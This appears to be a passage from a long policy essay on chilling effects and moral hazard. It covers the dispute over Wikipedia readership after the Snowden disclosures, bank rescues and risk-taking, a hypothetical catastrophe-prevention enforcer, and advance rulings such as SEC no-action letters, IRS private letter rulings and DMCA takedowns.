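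Bentham's prisoners had rules to break and punishments to fear, so we can't infer from them how people act when they are watched doing something legal. If Foucault's argument extends to such people, they should give up some lawful reading once they learn that someone may be looking. Researchers could test this after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about programs that collected internet communications on a huge scale. The programs were already running, but few people had known about them.

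### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for a change in what people read on Wikipedia. He selected 48 English articles that matched the terrorism keywords on the US Department of Homeland Security's list for monitoring social media, which include "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". Readers opened these articles more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

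He also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave an average rating of 2.62 for how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. That was higher than their ratings for how sensitive the topics were or how much trouble they might cause, but below the midpoint of 3.

Readers opened the articles about 2.78 million times a month on average before June 2013 and about 2.25 million times a month afterwards. Penney puts the fall at about 19.5 percent, though the two averages give 19 percent.

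An average can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with Snowden. If interest in terrorism had been declining since 2012, the later months would have had a lower average anyway. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series, a method that researchers often use to study the effects of new laws. They fit one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. The first line, extended forward, is an estimate of what would have happened without the event. If the second line starts well below it, something changed suddenly, and if the second line has a different slope, the trend changed too. In symbols,

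Y = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (0 before the event, 1 after) + β₃ × (months since the event) + error,

where Y is the number of views in a month. β₁ is the original trend, β₂ is the sudden change and β₃ is the change in trend.

The model's first estimate was an immediate drop of 995,085 views, more than 30 percent of the total for May 2013, with no clear change in trend. But fighting between Israel and Hamas had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the estimated drop was 693,617 views, or just under 25 percent. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards. Penney thought this pointed to a long-term and possibly permanent chilling effect.

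English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 percent of its views in the same month, so a general decline leaves roughly 10 percentage points unexplained. Overall traffic then started growing again, while views of the terrorism articles kept falling. Penney also checked groups of articles about domestic security, infrastructure and popular subjects, and none showed both a sudden drop and a reversed trend.

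### The government's statistician

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had sued the NSA in March 2015 over "Upstream" surveillance, in which the agency taps the main cables carrying internet traffic. For the case to proceed, the foundation had to show that the surveillance harmed it, and losing readers would count as harm. Penney submitted a version of his study as the foundation's expert. The government hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine the study.

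In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, two in May and 11 later. He concluded that the revelations could not have caused the decline in the 35. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a single news story can determine an article's busiest month. An article could peak in November 2012, return to normal and still lose readers in June 2013.

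Salzberg also pointed out that only 16 of the 32 monthly totals fell inside the model's 95 percent confidence interval, and said that about 95 percent of them should have. But such an interval normally describes uncertainty about the fitted line, so it can be narrow even if individual months scatter widely around that line. The scatter shows that many other things influenced what people read, which is a reason for caution about the model but doesn't refute it.

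His objection about April 2013 is more damaging. The Boston Marathon bombing that month sent readers to articles such as "Jihad" and "Ammonium nitrate". Views of the 47 articles other than "Hamas" reached about 3.19 million in April, then fell to 2.89 million in May and 2.12 million in July. More than a quarter of the decline from April to July happened before Snowden's disclosures in June. The April surge also raised the end of the pre-June trend line, which made the drop in June look larger.

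The time of year also matters, because people use Wikipedia less in summer, when many students are away. Six of the 15 months from June 2013 onward were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before. Salzberg found that views of the terrorism articles were significantly lower in summer, and the model did not adjust for this.

He also thought the comparison groups were poorly chosen. Before June 2013, views of the terrorism articles were rising, while views of the security articles were roughly flat and views of the infrastructure articles were falling. Because these trends already differed, the comparison groups are a weak guide to how views of the terrorism articles would have changed without the revelations.

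### Moving the break to May

Penney answered in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) that individual articles are noisy and that adding them together reveals the trend. He tested whether a break in March, April or May fitted the data better than one in June. The June break fitted best in 46 of his 48 tests.

Salzberg replied in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that there were only 32 different tests. A third of the tests used average views per article instead of total views, which changes the units but not the result. The sets of articles also overlapped heavily. More importantly, every test compared one single-break model with another. None included the bombing or the summer, so they couldn't rule out either as an explanation.

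The appendix to Penney's reply gives estimates for the 23 articles that people had rated most sensitive:

| | Break in June 2013 | Break in May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly change in views before the break | +21,384 | +22,020 |
| Immediate drop | 224,931 | 152,067 |
| Monthly change in views after the break | −7,984 | −12,384 |
| Share of variation explained | 63 percent | 57 percent |

Placing the break in June fits the data somewhat better, but placing it in May, before the revelations, also produces a large and statistically significant drop. The model is therefore not precise enough about the timing to tie the change to Snowden.

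Frightened readers would avoid sensitive topics first, so these 23 articles should be the best test of fear. But the four topics rated most sensitive were improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, which people also look up after a bombing. We would therefore expect the most sensitive articles to lose the most readers after April whether readers were frightened or had just lost interest in the bombing.

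Salzberg collected newer figures, from July 2015 to November 2018, to see whether the decline lasted. In many months, average views were about as high as their peak before June 2013. Penney objected that the newer figures included readers on phones, while his did not. Salzberg then made a rough adjustment for phones and still found no lasting decline.

The adjustment also revealed a weakness in the original study, which left out views from phones. Phones accounted for about 12 percent of English Wikipedia views in January 2012 and 32 percent in August 2014. Even if people had kept reading the same amount, a count without phones would have fallen from 88 percent of the total to 68 percent, a decline of 23 percent. The shift to phones was gradual, so it helps explain the downward trend more than it explains the sudden drop.

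The newer figures do not prove that readers had stopped holding back, because views rose around major terrorist attacks in those years and might have risen further without surveillance. But there is now little evidence of a permanent decline. Views did dip in mid-2013, and the dip was deeper for terrorism articles than for Wikipedia as a whole. Snowden's revelations, fading interest in the Boston Marathon bombing and the start of summer may all have contributed, but nobody has separated their effects.

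The courts did not settle the statistical dispute. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency* records that a judge dismissed the case in October 2015, that an appeals court revived Wikimedia's part of it in 2017, and that the government won again in December 2019. The appeals court, the Fourth Circuit (2021), ruled that September that the case could not continue without exposing state secrets. It addressed the loss of readers in one sentence, agreeing with the lower court that the loss was not "fairly traceable" to the surveillance. In February 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

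### Searches, surveys and interviews

Research on search engines suggests a smaller effect. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate how sensitive 282 search terms were, then used Google's figures to track searches for them in 11 countries. After June 2013, searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent. In the United States the fall was mainly in terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government, while in other countries searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

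Penney describes several limits to this study. Google publishes scaled figures instead of raw counts, the study had no true control group, and some people may have made the same searches on another search engine. Salzberg adds that the effect appears smaller and is no longer statistically significant in a 2017 version that accounts for more variables.

Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. He found that people changed their behavior after the revelations but that the changes "faded quickly". This matters because an enforcer would operate for decades. All these studies measure how people reacted to news. People who had lived under an enforcer all their lives might be used to it and ignore it, or they might have adapted so thoroughly that researchers would have no earlier behavior to compare with theirs.

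More people reported changes in surveys than one would expect from the traffic figures. The Pew Research Center surveyed 475 American adults in late 2014 and early 2015, and 87 percent had heard of the government's surveillance programs. Of these, 34 percent had done at least one thing to hide information from the government. They may not have given up any activity, since someone who uses a safer browser might read as much as before. In an October 2013 survey of 520 American writers by PEN, a writers' organization, 16 percent said they had avoided searches or websites on topics that might look suspicious. PEN had a stake in the answer, since it later joined Wikimedia's lawsuit.

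Interviews give a better idea of what people gave up. Andrea Forte and colleagues spoke to Wikipedia editors in 2015, and one said they had avoided adding references to the article on Snowden in case someone traced the name. Stephenson Waters interviewed seven American journalists the same year, and all had changed their behavior to some degree. Journalists have an unusually good reason to do so, because surveillance could expose their sources even if the journalists themselves are safe.

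*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), by Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues, reports interviews in which people in Uganda and Zimbabwe described censoring themselves and becoming more careful about whom they dealt with. They live under governments that arrest critics, so their caution is poor evidence about surveillance that never leads to punishment.

### Fear or conformity

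Someone who stopped reading about car bombs after June 2013 may have worried that an official would mistake their curiosity for a plot. Kaplow models this kind of fear, and in his model the chilling effect disappears if the enforcer never punishes anyone by mistake.

Penney later argued in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) that lawyers have focused too much on fear of punishment, and that chilling effects are mainly a form of conformity. In his account, people who are being watched, or who are unsure what is allowed, take cues from what others seem to expect. They may fall silent, but they may also say and do more of what they think is normal.

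Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment in *Under Surveillance* (2016) supports this view. She reminded some participants that the government monitored online activity, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State. She asked whether they would respond to it and what they thought most other Americans believed. Among people who considered surveillance justified, the reminder made those who thought they were in the minority less willing to speak up. It did not have this effect on people who considered surveillance unjustified.

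Neither opinion about airstrikes was illegal, and people who approve of surveillance presumably feel they have little to fear from it, so fear of punishment doesn't explain their silence well. But Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about an invented post, and they might have behaved differently in real arguments with friends.

Other evidence fits the conformity theory less well. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert ran an experiment in 2013 in which participants risked having embarrassing behavior exposed online, and found little sign that this made them conform. But the participants had some choice about accepting the exposure, so those who accepted it may have been those who minded it least. Marthews and Tucker's American results also look more like fear than conformity, because searches fell mainly for terms that people associated with trouble.

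The two explanations have different consequences for an enforcer that never punishes lawful acts. Suppose a person goes ahead with a lawful act if its value *v* exceeds

*qs* + *n*,

where *q* is the chance of wrongful punishment, *s* is the cost of that punishment and *n* is the discomfort of being seen to do something unusual. Let the act be worth 5, the chance of wrongful punishment one in 100,000, the punishment 1 million and the discomfort 6. The person faces a total cost of 16 and gives up the act. A perfectly accurate enforcer that everyone trusted would remove 10 of the 16, but the remaining 6 would still be enough to put the person off.

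The size of *n* would depend on who people thought was watching. They might not care what a machine knew about their reading if they were sure it would never tell anyone. They would probably care more if its records could reach a government or an employer, or if they believed the enforcer's builders approved of only some ways of living. In that case people might conform on matters far outside the enforcer's mandate, even though it had made no mistakes and no threats about those matters. The test of spread is meant to detect this kind of conformity.

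Watching less might help with this, but greater accuracy would not. An enforcer that monitored only laboratories and data centers would give people less reason to worry about what they read than one that monitored everyone's searches, as long as they could verify what it was watching. After June 2013, the American public had good reason to doubt official assurances about what the government was watching.

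## Bank rescues and the risk-taking they invite

Chinese editors and American cryptographers held back because a stronger authority might punish them, but banks can become careless because one might rescue them. This carelessness is easier to measure than most self-restraint, because governments record which banks they rescue and banks report what they lend.

### Lending in a panic

A lender of last resort, usually a central bank, lends to banks that cannot get money anywhere else. Banks may need one because depositors can withdraw their money at any time, while the banks' loans take years to be repaid. Suppose a bank owes depositors $90 and has $10 in cash, plus loans that will eventually bring in $90. It is solvent, since it has $100 to cover $90. But if all its depositors want their money today, it has to sell the loans in a hurry. If buyers pay a fifth less than the loans are worth, the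 bank raises $72. Together with its cash, that makes $82, which is less than it owes, so it fails. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw their money therefore has good reason to withdraw first.

In *Lombard Street* (1873), the English journalist Walter Bagehot set out the standard remedy, which *Bagehot for Central Bankers* sums up as "lending freely against good collateral at a penalty rate". In the example, the central bank could lend 80 against the loans and get its money back later. Asking for collateral keeps out banks whose loans have gone bad, and the high interest rate encourages banks to try other lenders first. Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to announce this policy in advance, so that depositors would know a sound bank could always borrow.

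*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews evidence that such lending works. During the Great Depression, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta supported troubled banks more generously than its counterpart in St. Louis, and significantly fewer banks in its territory suspended business. But most banks that fail are insolvent. In historical American records that gave a cause, examiners blamed a run or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures. Bagehot's rule would not have saved most of these banks, so a government that wants to prevent such failures has to absorb losses as well as lend.

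### A safe loan and a risky one

Suppose a bank's owners put in 10, borrow 90 from depositors and lend out all 100. A safe loan repays 106. A risky loan repays 115 four times out of five and 50 otherwise, for an average of 102. The depositors are content if they get 90 back on average.

If the bank's creditors watch it and expect no rescue, they charge more to fund the risky loan. They will get only 50 if the loan fails, so they demand 100 if it succeeds. That leaves the owners 15 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or 12 on average. The owners therefore choose the safe loan, which leaves them 16.

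If depositors are sure the government will repay them, they accept 90 whatever the bank does. The risky loan then leaves the owners 25 in good times, or 20 on average, so they switch to it.

| Average amounts | Safe loan | Risky loan, no rescue expected | Risky loan, rescue certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners receive | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| Depositors receive | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Government pays | 0 | 0 | 8 |
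| Total value of the loan | 106 | 102 | 102 |

The owners gain 4 by switching to the risky loan, and the government loses 8. The owners get nothing when the risky loan fails, even if the government rescues the bank, so a rescue that covers only depositors is enough to change their choice. They switch once depositors think the chance of a rescue is above about 44 percent.

Many depositors do not pay attention to their bank's risk, although the example assumes they do. A guarantee can't make these depositors much less careful. *Failing Banks* (2025) used public accounts from before the United States had federal deposit insurance to estimate each bank's risk of failing. Almost half of the banks that failed had a predicted risk above 20 percent over three years, compared with 2.5 percent for banks in general. Yet hardly any bank paid enough interest to make up for such a risk.

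Some economists also think a rescue could make banks more careful. If owners expect a protected bank to survive longer and borrow more cheaply, they have more to lose by ruining it. Which effect is larger depends on how banks behave.

### German and American banks

Governments rescue banks that are already in trouble, so comparing rescued banks with others would not show whether rescues invite risk-taking. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, dealt with this problem in two steps, using records of all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, 8 percent of the banks were in official distress, meaning they would not have survived without support. Most received capital from their banking association's insurance fund, and the rest merged with healthier banks.

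The first step estimated how likely each bank was to receive capital if it got into trouble. This depended partly on regional politics. Rescues were less common around state elections, for example, and more common in states that had rescued a larger share of distressed banks the year before. The second step tested whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often. The published version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012), found that they did. Raising the expected chance of rescue by two standard deviations increased the probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. In one of the earlier estimates, an increase of that size meant going from a 38 to an 89 percent chance of rescue.

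This method works only if the regional factors influence rescues without directly influencing risk. An election date probably meets that condition. A state's history of rescues is less likely to, because it may reflect long-standing weaknesses in the local economy, although Dam and Koetter adjusted for unemployment, growth and business failures.

They also tested whether supervisors could reduce the extra risk. Warnings made no difference. Interfering with a bank's management, for instance by rejecting an appointment, lowered the probability of distress by about 0.6 percentage points. Fines lowered it by 0.45 points, though that estimate is less certain. Fines also reduced risk on almost all the other measures, but action against managers did not.

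*Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) studied a U.S. program that invested $205 billion of government capital in financial firms during the 2008–2009 crisis. Of the 521 firms in the sample, 416 applied and 329 won approval. The study compared the approved firms with similar firms that the government had turned down.

Approved banks did not lend significantly more than refused banks, but they made riskier loans. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with refused banks. They also moved money from safe securities into risky ones. Their capital-to-asset ratio improved by 13.6 percent relative to refused banks, yet their risk of default rose by 21.4 percent. Duchin and Sosyura (2014) explain in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* that most of the shift occurred within categories of assets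 that the regulators' capital ratios treated alike, so the banks looked safer on paper.

Fifty-one firms won approval but never took the money, and they increased their risk by about as much as the banks that did. This suggests that banks were responding to the signal that the government would support them. But riskier mortgages also became a smaller share of lending at the refused banks, so part of the gap between approved and refused banks came from banks that had learned they would not get that support. The Treasury did not choose banks at random, though the results held when Duchin and Sosyura compared closely matched firms.

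Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, found that German savings banks took less risk after a lawsuit led to the removal of their state guarantees in 2001. But another study, which Duchin and Sosyura discuss, found that German banks generally became more cautious after regulators forced them to accept capital. Compulsory support in Germany meant that a bank was in trouble and that officials would be watching it closely, whereas approval in America meant that officials thought a bank was worth backing. Expecting a rescue can therefore encourage banks to take risks, even if a rescue on strict terms makes them more cautious.

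### The guarantee of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States, failed on March 10, 2023, after a run. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000, but about 88 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Two days later the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that they would protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The rescue did not cover shareholders or managers. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* puts the cost at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC set out to recover from other banks.

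GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) that the guarantee probably helped prevent further instability, though it could not separate the guarantee's effect from that of an emergency lending program announced the same day. GAO also warned that the guarantee could encourage risk-taking, but it based this on earlier research and interviews with four academics, not on what banks did afterwards.

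The legal scholar Michael Ohlrogge (2023), in *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, found that uninsured depositors lost money in 63 percent of bank failures between 1992 and 2007 but in only 6 percent from 2008 onwards. By law, the FDIC must normally choose the cheapest way of protecting insured depositors, and it needs special approval to spend more on protecting the others. It had obtained that approval for just two failed banks, both in March 2023. In other cases it usually sold the whole bank, with a subsidy, to a buyer who took on all the deposits.

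Depositors who based their expectations on these figures would have raised their estimate of the chance of a rescue from 37 percent to 94 percent. In the earlier example, that increase would lead the bank to choose the risky loan over the safe one. Silicon Valley Bank's own depositors evidently were not confident of a rescue, or they would not have run.

Ohlrogge thinks the FDIC expanded its own mission. It had done so twice before, and Congress intervened each time, in 1951 and 1991. The published version, Ohlrogge (2025), also suggests that the agency had too few staff in 2008 to handle failures any other way, and then continued the practice. Under either explanation, the rescues became broad despite the FDIC's narrow legal mandate.

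### Keeping banks guessing

Many central bankers have preferred not to say whom they would rescue. E. Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called this "constructive ambiguity" in Senate testimony in May 1990 (reproduced in Wrightson's *E. Gerald Corrigan*). The authorities would leave open what they would do for a troubled bank, and how and when. Corrigan acknowledged that markets dislike uncertainty and said that this was the point.

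His approach is strategic ambiguity applied to rescues. A government that promises never to rescue anyone is hard to believe, because in a panic it will probably find a rescue cheaper than refusing one, but promising always to rescue encourages the risky loan. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* models a rescuer that commits to helping only some of the time. The bank then holds more capital and cash than the minimum, unless holding them is too expensive. In the earlier example, the rescuer would need to keep the expected chance of rescue below 44 percent.

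Dam and Koetter's regulator tries to be unpredictable, but banks can still estimate their odds of rescue from their own size, their local politics and past rescues. The study's estimates imply an average expected rescue probability of about 64 percent. Large banks were more likely to receive support, so ambiguity was probably least convincing for the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

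Refusing one rescue may not make investors much more careful. Hett and Schmidt found that American investors paid less attention to the risks of individual financial firms after the government helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. That attention fell further, almost to nothing, after the government let Lehman Brothers fail that September. Investors presumably gave more weight to what the government did next. Federal Reserve lending had averaged under $250 million a day in the five years before August 2007, and it peaked at more than $400 billion in October 2008 (Lacker, *Last-Resort Lending*, 2024).

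Ambiguity also frightens people who have little to fear. In March 2023, depositors withdrew money from many smaller banks, at least some of which were sound, while the largest banks gained deposits at first. A clear promise might have kept more of that money in place, as Bagehot intended. But the same promise would have told every bank and depositor how much they could rely on the government. Predictability reduces excess caution and increases reliance, and a backstop cannot easily have the first effect without the second. (The economist Edward Lazear found that police face a related choice when they decide whether to announce where they will enforce a speed limit.)

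### A backstop against catastrophe

Suppose a laboratory's experiments have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost the laboratory 100 and everyone else far more. A safety team costs 3 and reduces the chance to 1 percent. This reduces the laboratory's expected loss by 4, so the laboratory pays for the team.

With an enforcer that blocks nine out of ten catastrophes free of charge, the team saves the laboratory only 0.4, so the laboratory closes the team. The chance of catastrophe falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but it would have fallen to 0.1 percent if the laboratory had kept the team. If the enforcer blocked only three out of four, the chance would be 1.25 percent, higher than without an enforcer.

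A perfect enforcer would avoid this problem, but only if people knew it was perfect. People would still need to prevent the smaller accidents outside its narrow mandate, which limits how much they would cut back on precautions. A laboratory that pays for its own fires and leaks has reason to employ someone to prevent them. Governments might be more tempted to cut back on work that matters only in a catastrophe, such as monitoring for engineered diseases or practicing for an emergency.

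Such skills can be hard to rebuild. Before the Federal Reserve existed, banks in many American cities belonged to clearinghouses, which settled payments between them. In a panic, a clearinghouse could issue emergency certificates backed by all its members, have them suspend withdrawals together and check which were solvent. New York's clearinghouse worked less well in later panics than in 1873, but sound banks rarely failed in a run, even without government help. Once central banks and deposit insurers took over much of this work, banks had less reason to keep practicing it. Correia and colleagues write that economists still know too little about how banks survive runs without government support.

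Whoever provides a backstop may have to take over work that others stop doing. With deposit insurance, runs close fewer banks, so supervisors usually have to decide when to close a failing one. Similarly, an enforcer that found laboratories neglecting their own checks might start inspecting them, which would widen its role even if its list of prohibitions stayed the same.

Whether an enforcer encourages risk-taking depends on what it does for the person who took the risk. A guarantor clearly rewards risk, because it lets a gambler keep any winnings and passes the losses to someone else, as the government does with the risky loan. An enforcer that stops a forbidden act leaves the actor with no winnings, and if it also imposes a penalty, the actor is worse off for having tried. Yudkowsky's Sysop falls in between, because its error message gives nothing to someone who wants to build a weapon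 but protects a careless experimenter without penalty.

Charging for protection is one remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that follows when governments act as unpaid insurers of last resort. The United States once promised to cover some of nuclear power companies' liability, but phased this out because of such concerns and made the industry share more of the risk. Companies that have to pay for one another's accidents also have a reason to watch one another.

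The enforcer could instead fine the laboratory 100 for every catastrophe it had to block. The safety team would again save the laboratory 4, so the team would be worth keeping. But as in the railroad model, a heavy fine would encourage overcompliance if the boundary was unclear. A fine that depended on how careless the laboratory had been would do less harm, provided the enforcer could judge carelessness accurately and the laboratory knew in advance what counted as enough care.

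## Clear rules, safe harbors and advance rulings

Many of the cryptographers, editors and publishers in the earlier cases held back because they did not know where the limit was. The obvious remedy is to publish the limit, or at least to answer people who ask about it, so that a laboratory, for example, would know in advance how much care is enough. Governments have tried both approaches, with mixed results.

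### When to decide what a law requires

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that bright-line rules usually take more work to write than standards because they settle a law's meaning in advance, but standards take more work to use because people have to predict what a court will decide and the court then has to decide it.

Rules suit acts that are frequent and similar. Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, gives the example of a dry cleaner that has to dispose of hazardous fluids. Suppose it costs $1 million to work out the right method and write it into a rule. Each dry cleaner then saves $1,800 in legal advice, and one in 100 has a dispute that costs $50,000 less to resolve. The rule saves an average of $2,300 per business, so it pays for itself if it covers more than about 435 businesses. If only a dozen firms use a process, it is cheaper to wait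 and see whether a dispute arises.

Rules also change what people do, because more people learn what the law requires and act accordingly when it is easy to find out. A court applying a standard might reach a wiser decision than the rule makers did, but that decision can't guide a dry cleaner who had no way to predict it.

A backstop enforcer would seldom intervene, but a clear rule could still be worth writing in advance instead of deciding each case as it comes. Kaplow points out that the people who have to choose how to act can far outnumber the cases that reach a court. For example, thousands of laboratories might need to know whether they could run an experiment, even if the enforcer stopped only one laboratory in a decade.

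Court decisions can gradually turn a standard into something like a rule, as those of the French Constitutional Council did. Kaplow considers this a slow and expensive way to produce guidance, since many cases settle without a ruling and a useful precedent can take decades. An enforcer that hardly ever acted would create even fewer precedents. In the meantime, people would follow their advisers' predictions, much as new Chinese websites followed those of their software supplier.

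### What a bright line gets wrong

European Union competition law generally exempts certain agreements between suppliers and dealers, such as exclusive dealing, from prohibition if the firms' market shares are below 30 percent. Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, uses this threshold to show what a perfectly clear rule would do. A firm with a 29 percent share could go ahead with an agreement that barely benefited it, while a firm with 31 percent would have to give up a very valuable one.

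People can also arrange their conduct to stay within a limit. If the limit on a hazardous experiment is 80 units, a laboratory that wants to run 150 can set up two projects of 75. The enforcer could forbid splitting a project to avoid the limit, but it would then have to judge why the laboratory had two projects, which would turn part of the rule into a standard.

Kaplow notes that tax codes and environmental regulations make extremely fine distinctions, and an enforcer could likewise exempt every harmless case it could think of. But people have to learn about each exemption and check whether it covers them. Suppose an exemption would permit 50 harmless experiments, each worth 1,000, and 10,000 laboratories would each spend 10 finding out whether they qualify. The exemption is worth 50,000 but costs 100,000, so the simpler rule is better even though it forbids harmless work.

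An advance ruling avoids some of these costs by settling the question only for the person who asks, before they act. Kaplow observes that the difference between rules and standards largely disappears when an authority judges proposed conduct.

### No-action letters

A company that is unsure whether a plan would break American securities law can describe it to the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and ask for a no-action letter. If the staff grant the request, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement action on the facts described. The SEC's *No Action Letters* adds that the staff sometimes let others in substantially similar circumstances rely on the letter, and that the staff can change their position later.

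A no-action letter gives limited protection. The SEC's staff promise only that they will not recommend charges, and the SEC (1980) cautioned that the letters do not officially express the Commission's views. Private investors can still sue, and judges can disagree with the staff. Yet one SEC division was issuing more than 1,000 letters a year at that time, so companies evidently found even this limited protection useful. The practice continues in new fields. In November 2026 the staff told a company called Molecule that they would not recommend charges over its tokens for funding scientific research, according to *SEC staff gives Molecule no-action relief for scientific research tokens* (Wynn, 2026).

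In one busy area, however, the staff have stopped replying. SEC Rule 14a-8 governs when a company must put a shareholder's proposal to a vote of all shareholders. A company that wanted to leave out a proposal used to ask the staff whether they would object. According to SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), the staff stopped considering almost all such requests in November 2025. A company could still get a letter by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, but the staff relied on that declaration alone. In August 2026 they stopped sending these letters too, saying that they needed the time to review other filings. A month later the Commission proposed abolishing the rule and leaving the matter to state law and companies' governing documents, according to SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*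 (2026).

The change was a rare test of what happens when people lose access to advance answers. Some observers expected companies to exclude proposals freely. Instead, companies filed 48.5 percent fewer exclusion notices for meetings held by the end of June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff (2026), in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*. That count exaggerates the fall, because the 2026 figure leaves out notices from before the November announcement. Morrison (2026), in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*, reports figures for full years ending in June:

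| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 864 | 726 |
| Company letters seeking to exclude proposals | 355 | 227 |
| Proposals excluded | 192 | 174 |
| Share of proposals excluded | 22 percent | 24 percent |

Companies tried to exclude fewer proposals but succeeded more often, with 77 exclusions for every 100 letters, compared with 54 the year before. The staff's withdrawal removed both a source of reassurance and an obstacle, since the staff had previously been able to reject a company's argument. The two effects roughly canceled out, so the share of proposals that companies excluded hardly changed.

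*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that companies worried more about lawsuits without the staff's agreement. This seems to have made them more careful about challenging proposals from investors who could take them to court. Holt and colleagues found that the share of exclusion notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and similar investors fell by more than half, while the share aimed at one prolific individual, John Chevedden, nearly doubled. Pension funds can afford to sue, and after New York State's did, a federal court ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include the fund's proposal on deforestation. However, a few individuals submit so many proposals that their choices can distort the figures.

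### Private letter rulings

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives taxpayers a firmer answer, called a private letter ruling. A taxpayer who is planning a transaction sends the IRS the documents, a legal argument and a full account of the facts, which the taxpayer declares to be true under penalty of perjury. IRS lawyers study the request, usually for several months. If they are inclined to refuse, the taxpayer can meet them to argue the case. In 2025 the standard fee rose from $38,000 to $43,700, although people and businesses with lower incomes pay much less.

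A taxpayer who described the facts accurately and carried out the plan as described can rely on the ruling. The IRS can revoke a ruling it later considers mistaken, but it does not usually apply the change to what the taxpayer has already done. It publishes rulings with the names removed, but other taxpayers cannot cite them as precedent. The IRS refuses to rule on a long list of subjects, including many that depend heavily on the facts.

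Many taxpayers prefer not to ask for an advance ruling. The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati argued in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009) that asking puts a taxpayer at a strategic disadvantage, because it shows experts a doubtful plan that an ordinary auditor might never have noticed. A taxpayer who expects a refusal can withdraw the request, but the IRS lawyers generally still report it to the officials who would audit the taxpayer's return.

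Suppose a plan would save $1 million in tax and has a 60 percent chance of being lawful. A taxpayer who asks the IRS for a ruling, and drops the plan if the IRS refuses, can expect to gain $600,000 minus the $43,700 fee, or $556,300. If the taxpayer goes ahead without asking, an audit that finds the plan unlawful will cost the $1 million in tax plus a 20 percent penalty. The plan is then worth an average of $952,000 if the chance of an audit is 10 percent, but only $520,000 if an audit is certain. Asking is the better choice once the chance of an audit exceeds about 92 percent.

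People who expect a backstop enforcer to notice everything would therefore have a stronger reason than most taxpayers to ask for a ruling. But a cautious person with a probably lawful plan worth $40,000 might neither pay $43,700 for a ruling nor go ahead without one.

### A safe harbor that rewards removal

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, protects online platforms from damages when their users infringe copyright. A platform that hosts users' files does not have to search them for infringements. To keep its protection, it must designate someone to receive complaints, have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and promptly remove material when it learns that the material is infringing or when a copyright owner sends a proper takedown notice.

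Ignoring a notice is not illegal in itself, but a platform that does so gives up its guaranteed protection. It may have to defend itself in court even if the material is lawful and it owes nothing. Ordinary statutory damages can reach $30,000 for each work, so a platform, like the Chinese websites, has little reason to take a risk over any one item. Removal is much safer because section 512 also protects platforms from their users' claims when they remove material in good faith.

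For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield drew a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests that an online archive received over six months, almost all about Google's web search. About 4 percent of the requests targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work. Another 28 percent were of questionable validity, for instance because they did not identify the work properly or because the use looked like fair use, which copyright law permits. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70 percent were questionable, and more than a third still were after excluding one very active sender.

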